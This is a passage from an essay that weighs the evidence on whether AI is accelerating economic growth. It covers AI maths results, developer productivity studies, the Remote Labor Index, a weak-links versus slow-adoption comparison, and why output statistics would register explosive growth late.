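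Much of this took very little computing. In October, OpenAI announced solutions to 372 problems, which on average took computing equivalent to about three hours of reasoning by its public models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Its agents solved roughly 9% of the approximately 4,000 problems they were set.

These results are overwhelming evidence that AI can surpass people at one kind of difficult thinking, but they are poor evidence about growth, because a proof needs no materials, customers or physical trials. Even the results that sound practical have had little effect so far. One is a method for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of the world's computing. It needs fewer steps in theory, but the blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody has yet found a case where it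 is faster in practice.

Something similar happened in arithmetic more than a century ago. Nordhaus recalls the "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once and who were in great demand in the nineteenth century. Calculating machines surpassed them completely, but the economy kept growing at about the same pace.

The count of solved problems also can't measure acceleration for long. At most 68 of the 100 problems are still open, and at a rate of 32 every six months, all of them would be solved within about 13 months.

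### Software

Software is a better place to look for economic effects, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched data on more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use to compare three generations of tools. Autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%, agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

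The gains shrank at each later stage. Developers with these tools started 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by weak links, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. In the formula for the kitchen firm, with this elasticity and a 57% weight on coding, chosen to fit the figures, 180% more code gives 30% more releases. Infinitely more code would give only 33% more releases. If that is right, programmers have already had nearly all the benefit that faster coding alone can bring, and further gains have to come from testing, review and deciding what to build.

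Another possible reason for the flat usage is that people have a limited number of hours to spend on apps, so twice as many apps just divide the same hours more thinly. If so, neither automating the remaining steps nor waiting for firms to adjust would raise usage much.

### Freelance work

Both examples concern a single occupation, but the Remote Labor Index is broader. According to Epoch AI, it consists of 240 real freelance projects, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work, from 23 fields including architecture, data analysis, video animation and game development. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and the score is the share of projects where its work is at least as good as a professional's.

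The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports 16.1% for the same model in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for the newest model. Part of the increase up to July came from better software around the models, which is as useful to an employer as a better model.

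Rises this fast can suddenly make AI worth using. The projects are worth a little over $580 each on average. Suppose a client can check an AI's attempt for $100 and has to hire a professional for $580 if it fails. Trying the AI first saves money only if it succeeds more than about 17% of the time. On these invented but plausible figures, no agent was worth trying in July, but by November the best one would have cut the client's costs by almost a quarter. A change that recent is unlikely to show up in the national accounts yet.

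The index still leaves out most of the economy. Its projects are self-contained and digital, so an AI could score 100% without being able to do physical work, such as installing cupboards, or jobs that depend on knowing a firm and its customers for years.

### Weak links or slow adoption?

The weak-link account predicts very high AI ability together with ordinary economic growth, but the same combination would appear if firms were slow to adopt AI and reorganise around it. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, examined more than 30 million code contributions and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. If even programmers still wrote most of their own code, people in other occupations had presumably adopted AI less.

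Slow reorganisation by firms might explain the gap that Demirer and colleagues found. Slow adoption by individuals can't, because the developers they studied were already using the tools. A firm with only enough reviewers for last year's volume of code will not release three times as much this year, but it may hire more reviewers or automate the reviews.

Some observations over the next few years would help to tell the two accounts apart:

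| Observation | If weak links dominate | If adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Releases by developers who have had the same tools for years | stay far behind coding activity | catch up as firms reorganise |
| New companies built around AI | run into the same limits as old ones | produce far more per employee |
| Spending on AI as its price falls | takes a shrinking share of income | takes a growing share |
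| Total gain in output from automating office work | levels off | keeps growing |

Comparing new and old companies could give the earliest answer, since a new company has no old habits to change. But researchers would have to count the new companies that fail as well as the famous successes. Spending is harder to interpret. If AI's share of spending grew, that would show it is spreading to new tasks, and economists who believe in weak links agree that growth speeds up once machines have taken over nearly all tasks.

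A modest rise in growth would not show whether a transition has begun. Even with weak links, the one-time gain from automating office work could add about two percentage points a year to growth for 20 years if the displaced workers found manual jobs. The same gain could sustain 10% annual growth in income per person for only about five years.

An older prediction shows how hard it is to infer economic growth from what computers can do. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected only a steady rise in productivity. Nordhaus thinks this was a mistake, because Simon assumed that capital's share of income would stay about the same. If machines could do everything, their owners would receive a growing share of income and reinvest part of it in more machines.

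Current AI abilities and growth rates also provide little evidence about whether a transition needs superhuman general AI. A system that solves famous mathematical problems but fails most freelance projects is neither superhuman in general nor a substitute for most workers, so Vinge and Hanson would both expect ordinary growth at this stage. They would disagree about what happens if machines learn to do nearly all jobs, including physical ones, about as well as a typical worker. If growth accelerated greatly at that point, while the best people were still ahead in many fields, it would refute the claim that superhuman general AI is necessary. If growth stayed ordinary for a decade or more after cheap machines of this kind had spread through the economy, that would be strong evidence against Hanson's argument.

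A software intelligence explosion would show up in the share of AI research done without people. It could be well advanced before any of the economic measures Nordhaus tracks changed.

### Why output figures would show it late

Statisticians have trouble measuring the value of new and free products. With mobile phones, Nordhaus's example, they may add the product to price indexes only after its price has fallen a long way, they struggle to account for improvements in quality, and they count a phone's free map or torch as worth nothing. AI creates the same problem, since measured output falls when a free chatbot answers a question that someone used to pay an adviser to answer. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, argued in 2015 that errors like these were hiding a productivity boom. Nordhaus thought the errors had been fairly small up to then, and pointed out that two of his tests, on capital's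 share of income and information capital's share of all capital, largely avoid such errors because they use amounts of money.

Even perfect statistics would give little warning. Suppose a new sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Growth of total output | New sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 0.7% |
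| 5 | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| 7 | 7.9% | 9% |
| 9 | 19% | 28% |
| 10 | 30% | 43% |

For the first five years, total growth would look like an ordinary boom. Five years later it would reach Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. It would take longer if the sector's products got cheaper, because they would then count for less in the total. Someone who counted the sector's robots, power stations or chip factories could see it doubling from the first year, though most sectors that start this way slow down while they are still small. The four-year doubling of output in Christiano's test would be complete only in the eleventh year.
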